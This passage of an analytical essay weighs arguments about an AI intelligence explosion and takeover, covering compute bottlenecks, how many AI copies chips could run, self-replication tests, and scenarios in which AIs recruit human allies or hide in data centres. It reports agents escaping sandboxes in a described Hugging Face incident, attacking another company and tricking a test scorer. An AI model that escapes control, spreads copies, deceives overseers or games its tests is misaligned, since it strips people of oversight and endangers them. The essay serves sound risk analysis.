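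Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations use noisy historical data. They also leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which might stop an explosion that the model would otherwise allow.

### How large an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden estimated how far software could improve before progress slowed down. They imagined a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much thinking. They guessed that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as it had been recently, with a median of 8.

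They also estimated a ceiling on efficiency gains. By one estimate, a human brain uses about 10^24 arithmetic operations to learn over a lifetime. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28, so matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. A better learner might be more efficient still, since people learn from limited and badly chosen data. They put the ceiling at between 10^6 and 10^16 times the starting efficiency, and admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

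They estimated that an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They thought thirty years of progress in one year would be very unlikely without a radically new approach to AI.

Much of this result comes from the initial jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so if software improved eight times as fast for a year without accelerating further, it would make eight years' worth of software progress, or four years' worth of AI progress overall. Their median assumptions, which allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, produce little acceleration after the jump. Each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. Someone who doubts that AI progress will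 speed up further AI progress could still expect several years' worth of progress in one year if AIs replaced all the researchers at once.

Their scenario starts after that replacement is complete, and nobody in it pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe. In practice, weaker AIs would probably make many of the easier improvements first, leaving a smaller jump for later.

A new AI also has to be trained, which can take months, so an AI that discovered better methods every week could not immediately switch to them. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Progress in that version was slower, but their broad conclusion did not change.

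### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The best support for Kruel's premise is that AI research needs experiments. Researchers often cannot tell from theory whether a new method will work, so they train models with it to find out. On a fixed stock of chips, a 900-fold increase in thinking would not add any computing power for experiments, and might reduce it, since a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

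Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it cannot. A taxi firm that is short of cars gains little by hiring more drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A common formula for research effort, with thinking *L* and computing for experiments *C* given equal weight, is

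*E* = [½*C*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

At *σ* = 1 this becomes the square root of *C* × *L*. If both inputs start at 1 and only thinking increases, the result depends heavily on *σ*.

| *σ* | Effort with 900 times the thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 (borderline) | 30 times | Unlimited |
| 2 (substitutes) | 240 times | Unlimited |

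Davidson and Houlden assume that *σ* is exactly 1. If it is 0.5, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would at most double the research effort, and Kruel would be largely right.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates *σ* from how much computing and how many researchers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and a company that can replace researchers with computing should respond by buying far more computing per researcher. The companies did, and the resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

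But the companies' best models also grew. If researchers need to test ideas on models of nearly that size, each useful experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw computing, their estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking and experiments are perfect complements.

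Whitfill and Wu find a software-only explosion at least possible under the estimate that puts *σ* above 1. Under the other estimate, with *σ* below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off by themselves, which they consider fairly implausible.

The paper used only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. It also lacked figures for research computing, so it assumed this was always a third of the computing each company used for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance and badly weakens the second estimate. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments about 90%. The two figures may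 use different definitions, but a gap that large shows how little outsiders know about how much computing companies use for research.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but they also let a company train a more powerful model on the same chips, so an experiment at the frontier still uses the same share of them. An AI might gain more by learning to predict how a large model will behave from tests on a small one. If human researchers needed experiments a hundredth of the full size and an AI needed only a thousandth, the AI could run ten times as many on the same chips. As with molecular machines, the outcome depends partly on how much more an AI could learn from each test than people do.

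The researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite generally expected large gains despite the shortage. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that 900 times as much thinking would speed up overall AI progress 2 to 20 times. In another set of interviews, researchers guessed they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. These are guesses from a few people about conditions none of them has experienced.

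Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI took over further tasks fast enough. But the model does not hold hardware fixed. Progress in one field of research helps others, and a richer economy pays for more research. The result is therefore evidence for a slower explosion that relies on ordinary industry, and much weaker evidence about an AI confined to the chips it already has.

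### Gains that need bigger computers or stop early

Fixed hardware could also hold back software because some improvements help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility and cites an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that training methods had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. If developers had stopped buying chips, they might have seen much less of this progress.

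In an extreme version of the problem, an AI's ability equals its computing power *T* multiplied by either *T* or its algorithmic efficiency *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is fixed, better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, and ability then stays at *T*². Nobody claims that real AI systems follow this rule exactly, but it shows why past progress on growing hardware may be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware.

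AI may also speed up some parts of the work but not others. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the part limiting it.

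### AI research by AI in 2026

The speed at which software improves is the most important quantity and one of the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from a 1.5-fold gain a year for the main stage of training small models to a tenfold gain for the whole process of building an AI. Tadepalli found that this uncertainty alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

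AI companies have better data and publish some of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the company's researchers sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. They used Anthropic's own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

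If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be larger, but it can't be calculated from the published share alone.

Other figures from the companies have also risen. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. But lines of code and hours of computing are inputs to research,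 and a company can increase both without making discoveries faster.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR, technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. But in a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though the programmers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than that current AI slows programmers down.

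Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This could be true even if each researcher's gain were really fourfold. In the formula above, quadrupling the thinking without adding computing doubles research effort if *σ* is 1, and raises it only 1.6-fold if *σ* is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues used these reports to devise a test of whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the number of points the index gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which is about 6.5. The third is the proportional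 increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, this increase has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right, and AI gave them no benefit at the start, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Passing the test would have required a roughly tenfold gain over that period. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration on their own.

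Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. The latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to keep strengthening.

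Forecasters disagree about how soon this could change. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records whether growth in effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The experts gave a median chance of 20% and the forecasters 8%. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of 60% or more that an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark has seen evidence that outsiders have not, though he based this forecast on public information. His forecast also differs from those METR collected, because an AI could do all the research and still progress at a steady pace if each new idea took proportionally more work to find.

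### How much of Kruel's premise survives

The premise, as Kruel stated it, is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of language prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers had more chips each year to make the discoveries behind this drop, but anyone could then use those discoveries on old chips. An AI that did the same work faster could improve considerably with no new hardware, even if *r* were below 1.

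The shortage of chips would probably slow an AI most when it needed to test ideas at full size or train a much larger successor. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, the shortage could limit progress soon after AIs took over the research. If they are substitutes, it might not do so until the AI was far beyond human ability. The published estimates of *σ* support both possibilities, and better estimates would probably have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

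An AI also would not have to obtain new hardware by itself. The world's supply of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year because companies want it, so an AI whose improvement had stalled for lack of chips might only have to wait for its developer's next delivery. Politics could slow those deliveries. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But such a delay would only make an intelligence explosion slower, and molecular machines would not be the only way to overcome it.

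It is also unclear which abilities an AI would improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter in the rest of the world. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it can't as easily check whether a political strategy is wise or a new protein machine will work. An AI might therefore become vastly better at AI research while improving much more slowly at deceiving people or designing molecules, the skills it would need in Yudkowsky's scenario. However, it might also discover a more general way of learning and catch up in everything else.

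## Copying itself to other computers

An AI that had stopped improving could still get more done by running more copies of itself. Its weights are a file, so copying them doesn't require a factory. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte, which a gigabit-per-second connection would transfer in a little over two hours.

To run the copy, an AI needs suitable chips with enough memory, money to rent them or a way to use them without permission, and a host who does not switch them off.

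### Which machines would do, and how many there are

The chips must hold all the weights in fast memory, along with a record of each task in progress. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, holds 80 gigabytes. A one-terabyte model therefore needs at least 13 H100s, and in practice uses 16, which fill two standard servers. Developers can compress each weight to half a byte and fit the model on one server, usually with some loss of quality. The best gaming cards hold about 32 gigabytes, so a model of this size could not spread across home computers the way a virus does, though smaller and weaker models can run on them.

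One loaded set of weights can serve many running copies at once, each working on its own task. Estimates of how many copies of an AI could exist usually count these running copies, not files. Switching off 16 chips might therefore stop hundreds of copies.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, where a chip that can do twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. About 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. If each set of weights needs 16 H100s, 16 million would be enough for about a million sets.

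Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of these machines at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, so even authorised copies of their models mostly run on other companies' computers.

Few suitable chips are likely to be idle. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An AI that used chips without permission would often be taking them from a paying customer, who might complain.

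Renting 16 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year, which is expensive but not prohibitive. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had about a million H100-equivalents on average, or a little under $2 an hour for each. A small customer would probably pay more, and rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026.

### From training computers to copies

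Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a model has enough computing power to run a great many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this to estimate how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second:

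10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years of running time

The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If training had taken a year, the computers could run that many copies at once. If it had taken three months, the computers would have to be four times as powerful, so they could run four times as many.

Karnofsky adapted both assumptions from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as one of its guides. An H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so finishing his training run in a year would take 16 million H100s running at full speed. Together they would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025.

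Known training runs are much smaller. Epoch AI's largest estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, was about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 10^14 operations per second, that is about 160,000 years of running time, roughly 2,000 times less than in Karnofsky's example. Newer models may have taken more operations to train, but their developers rarely publish the figure.

A developer also has many more chips than it uses for one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five leading developers used for all its research, training and products at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million). The table applies Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second to these chips.

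| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Copies at full paper speed | Copies at a tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 34 million | 3.4 million |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together | 6.1 million | 121 million | 12 million |
| All AI chips in operation | 16 million | 317 million | 32 million |

The last column is probably more realistic. To produce each fragment of a word, a chip has to read weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection, therefore estimated the number of running AIs from how fast chips can read their memory. Copies that share a set of weights can share some of this reading, but each still needs memory for its own task, which limits how many fit on a chip.

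The figure of 10^14 operations a second is also a guess. Cotra's central estimate for running a human-level AI was ten times higher, which would divide every number in the table by ten. But a model that used 100 billion of its weights at a time would need only about 2 × 10^11 operations per word fragment. At 10^14 operations a second, it would produce 500 fragments a second, far faster than a person writes, so it might need much less computing to keep pace with a human worker.

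Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the computers used to train a very powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the computing cluster sizes projected for about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking as ten million at human speed, though experiments would take just as long.

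Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips have better memory and connections. At the end of 2025, no single company could have run anywhere near Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, but a few more years of such growth could make this possible, if an AI of the right ability existed by then.

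### Whether an AI could spread by itself

In all of these calculations, the owner of the chips wants to run the copies. An AI spreading against its developer's wishes would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run them on and keep running there.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, copy weights out of a developer's systems, start a copy on new computers and keep it running. The five models tested could do many of the individual tasks, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. RepliBench simulated most outside services, such as payment processors.

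The institute designed the tests mainly to show what a model could not do. A model that fails an essential task probably can't spread by itself, but one that passes every task separately might still fail to do them all in sequence. If an AI had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. But it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, unless a failed attempt alerted somebody.

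According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain access to new computers and keep it. It also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

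More recent work has narrowed the gap a little. In May 2026 Futurism reported on an experiment in which AI models, when instructed to, successfully copied themselves onto another server. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, thought this was probably a first for AI models, though he noted that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades. He knew of no case of AI models doing this outside a laboratory. The experiment provides no evidence that a copy could support itself for months.

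An AI does not need to steal its weights if its developer has published them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so the developer's security would do nothing to contain such an AI.

METR (2024) found no decisive barrier to a population of rogue AI copies growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. Its researchers had at first expected a shortage of money to limit this growth, but then identified many ways even fairly weak agents might earn it. They still gave the scenario low priority, because many separate things would have to go right for the agents.

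Running a million copies would be much harder than running a thousand. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs two copies, each copy costs about $8,800 a year. A thousand copies would need 500 H100s and $8.8 million a year, which a moderately successful business could afford. A million would need 500,000 H100s, about 3% of all those running at the end of 2025, and $8.8 billion a year. The copies would also have to compete for work with legal AIs that had similar skills and no need to hide.

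The AI must also set up new installations faster than people shut down existing ones. Suppose each installation sets up another every ten days on average, and hosts close 5% of the installations each day. The population then grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If hosts close 20% a day, it shrinks by about 10% a day and halves in a week, even though each installation is still copying itself at the same rate.

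A model might find it easier to run rogue copies of itself inside the company that developed it, where the weights and chips already are. METR studied this danger in February and March 2026 and expected "the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months", as Vermes reported for Futurism.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that run a model's commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that the company had meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private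 data. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most often, they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also looked for solutions or access they could share.

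This is strong evidence that current agents can reach machines far outside their assigned environment when safeguards are weak, but much weaker evidence that they can copy themselves. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, while the models that chose those commands ran on OpenAI's chips. OpenAI has reported no copying of weights to outside machines. When OpenAI finally understood what was happening, it could stop the test and isolate the weights of the main model involved. Those steps would not have stopped a copy running elsewhere.

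The independent investigators did not examine how far the security breach went, so outsiders have to rely mainly on evidence from the companies. Hugging Face told The Record that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The slow response is more worrying for anyone relying on hosts to find rogue copies. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. In early July the company's security staff rebuilt the software the agents were using, which erased their message board, but the agents soon made another. OpenAI didn't start shutting down the tests until 19 July. It later found that monitoring it already used elsewhere, but not on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

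### More copies on the same chips

An AI with copies at a hundred hosts would be much harder to shut down than one with copies at a single host, because any copy that people missed could start again. Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find some servers that are safe from shutdown, perhaps by renting them through human allies. Chip ownership is concentrated, which would help people look for these servers. If the five largest owners cooperated, they could search 71% of the world's AI computing, but about 4.6 million H100-equivalents would still be in other hands.

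Copying adds no chips, however, so once an AI is using all the chips available to it, doubling the number of copies makes each one run about half as fast. More copies could earn money to rent more chips, but those chips still have to be manufactured, almost all of them by a single company in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If rogue copies take a larger share of the company's output, other users get less.

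Copies in a hundred data centres could survive a raid on any one of them, but all hundred would still depend on human workers.

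## Taking power through people and existing machines

A ruler can be powerful while depending on other people's work. Few dictators could run a power station, but they control the people who can. Similarly, an AI that needed technicians to keep its computers running could do great harm if it got people to act for it or gained control of existing machines. How much help it would need depends on whether it was trying to kill many people, kill everyone or rule over people.

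### Killing, extinction and control

People often use the word "doom" for all of these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. This makes the best-known estimates hard to compare, because two people who agreed about everything AI might do could still give different figures if only one of them counted a loss of control. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put his figure for doom at 10% to 20%, though he calls such figures wild guesses.

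Of the catastrophes an AI might cause, killing many people requires the least advanced technology. A disaster that killed 1% of the world's population would cause about 82 million deaths, and the Second World War killed roughly that many with the technology of the 1940s.

Killing everyone is far harder, because there are so many people and they live almost everywhere. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

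Taking control may require very few deaths. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, a country of 9 million people that surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. The example understates the difficulty of conquest, because a German army had already invaded and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. If an AI controlled every state, no outside army would remain to free anyone, but the AI would first have to overcome every state rather than one small country.

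People could also lose control without a fight. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a future in which people voluntarily give AIs more and more power until the AIs control what happens next, even though each AI does what its owner wants. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and mentions extinction only as one possible form of disempowerment.

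### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study led by Vermeer, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

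The team examined three threats that people already worry about. The table gives the team's conclusions, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length.

| Scenario | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
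| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them later | Possible, but the authors could not tell whether it was likely |
| Geoengineering | Somebody would have to make enormous amounts of powerful greenhouse gases in secret | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

For nuclear war, the authors considered a government that gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI that deceives the people who make those decisions, and an AI that gains unauthorised control of the weapons. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the war would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and would leave some farmland free of radiation. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

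They took pathogens more seriously. They thought a combination could probably be close to 100% lethal, but that people would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The AI would have to find and kill these survivors while the power stations and data centres it relied on were losing their staff.

The geoengineering scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases are much more potent greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the planet uninhabitable. Industry can already make such gases in bulk, so this route to extinction requires no molecular machines. But production on that scale would be hard to hide from international monitoring, and Vermeer and his colleagues were unsure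 what an AI would contribute to it.

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need:

1. The goal of causing extinction, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to survive without human maintainers, because it would have to go on killing after society had collapsed.

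They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The authors also note that a determined attacker might combine several methods, and that survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Only one of these requirements, surviving without human maintainers, requires an AI to replace human labour. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, molecular machines do this work. An AI that wanted to rule living people would not need to survive without them, but it would still need their cooperation and some control over physical systems.

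The study's reassuring conclusion depends partly on how the authors framed the question. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a plausible scenario can still leave room for doubt. The authors also chose the three threats in advance. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to these, and that RAND was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its researchers. The objection is fair, but the Observatory does not describe a fourth method, and one commenter complained about the lack of a concrete example.

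Its stronger objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Once in control, it could use any method, take as long as it liked, and order some people to attack others. The same commenter replied that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction. RAND did answer the question it had set itself, but its answer is no reason to think that an AI could not take over. An AI that later wanted to kill its workers would still have to replace them, but it would have plenty of time to do so.

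### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He asks readers to assume that the AIs want to do this and will work together, and leaves their reasons for other posts.

In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs' main advantage is their number. The several hundred million copies he expects would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or financial trader. Together they could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about those aliens, even though they had no bodies on Earth.

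The obvious defence is to switch off the data centres. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but most of his argument is about how they might get around it. They would behave well while companies put them to work throughout the economy, possibly in robots and weapons. Meanwhile, they would try to obtain a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers without interference. Human allies could buy or rent it for them. The AIs might recruit these allies with money, lies, threats or a sincere promise of good treatment after the takeover. Alternatively, the AIs might hide inside a company's own data centre and send its managers fake evidence of useful work.

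From a headquarters, the AIs could buy more property, recruit more allies and acquire weapons until governments were reluctant to attack them, as they are with many small countries today. The AIs would attack only when they expected to win. Karnofsky does not think keeping AIs scarce would solve the problem. If people ran human-level AI on only a few computers, an AI that escaped could rent or hack many others, with few rival AIs competing for them.

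He also replies to two common objections. One is that the AIs of different companies and governments would keep a balance of power. He says this would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people. The other is that there would be warning signs. He answers that civil wars and revolutions have them too, but people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

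His assumption that AIs would cooperate matters more than any of the numbers. If half the world's AIs stayed loyal, people would have a workforce as large as the rebels', plus the legal right to nearly all the computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves, which is weak evidence that AIs can cooperate. But agents that cooperate to cheat on a test might not do so to overthrow a government.

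Governments have begun to think about the problem. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants advised an American president on a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and militaries for unknown reasons. In the scenario, they caused a serious crisis without any new machines, though a scenario written for training is not evidence that such a crisis is likely.

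### A takeover that people pay for

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument about a cleverer AI. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed everything as normal. According to the post, nanotechnology is the wrong answer when people ask how a computer program could hurt anyone, because drones, hacking, robots and engineered diseases would be enough for an AI that could plan well.

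In the post's scenario, an AI begins as an adviser to the company that built it. Its advice is so good that the company follows it and keeps it secret from competitors. The AI then hacks into rival companies and installs copies of itself, or strikes a deal with their AIs. It persuades one company to let it design useful robots, which businesses and armies buy because their rivals are buying them. It might provoke a war to make them buy faster. After a few years, the AI controls the only systems through which people can follow what is happening, so it can choose what they see, and it can also choose whether to kill them.

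The post describes automating the economy as harder than killing people, and a commenter adds that "humans will be quite happy to cooperate" with the automation. This weakens Kruel's claim that an AI could not take over an economy without arousing suspicion, because companies would automate for profit and might not suspect anything. The AI would not own any factories, and its customers would pay for the robots.

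The post supports its argument with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which required no miraculous technology. The analogy is better than the post makes it seem, because most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 were local enemies of the Aztecs whom the Spanish had recruited as allies. But the Spanish could also fight in person, and they carried diseases to which the Aztecs had no resistance. An AI with no robots would depend on its allies for all the fighting.

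One commenter objected that the story requires a single AI, or a united group of them, to gain control of robot factories, drones and laboratories. If people kept control of those things, or used loyal AIs to guard them, the plan would fail however intelligent the AI was. This is probably the best practical objection, and it applies whether or not molecular machines are possible. Its weakness is that people would have to keep refusing to hand over control while competitors who handed it over grew richer or better armed.

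### Whether people would help

Both stories depend on human helpers, and there is now better evidence that AI can influence people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Kruel's image of a "brain the size of the moon" therefore exaggerates how much intelligence an AI would need to influence one person at a time.

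Donating money is legal, however, and a person can do it on the spot. Someone who helped an AI rent a building or hide a server would have weeks to become suspicious, ask a friend or call the police. Persuasion was less successful in some of the 2026 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which AI agents used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer, whose job includes checking requests from strangers, refused.

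A single refusal would not stop an AI that could approach thousands of people, but each approach carries a risk of exposure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI needs ten helpers and one in five people agrees, so it has to approach about 50 people. If each of them had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be only about 8%. If the AI disguised the work as an ordinary job, and this cut each person's chance of reporting it to 0.1%, the chance that nobody did would be about 95%.

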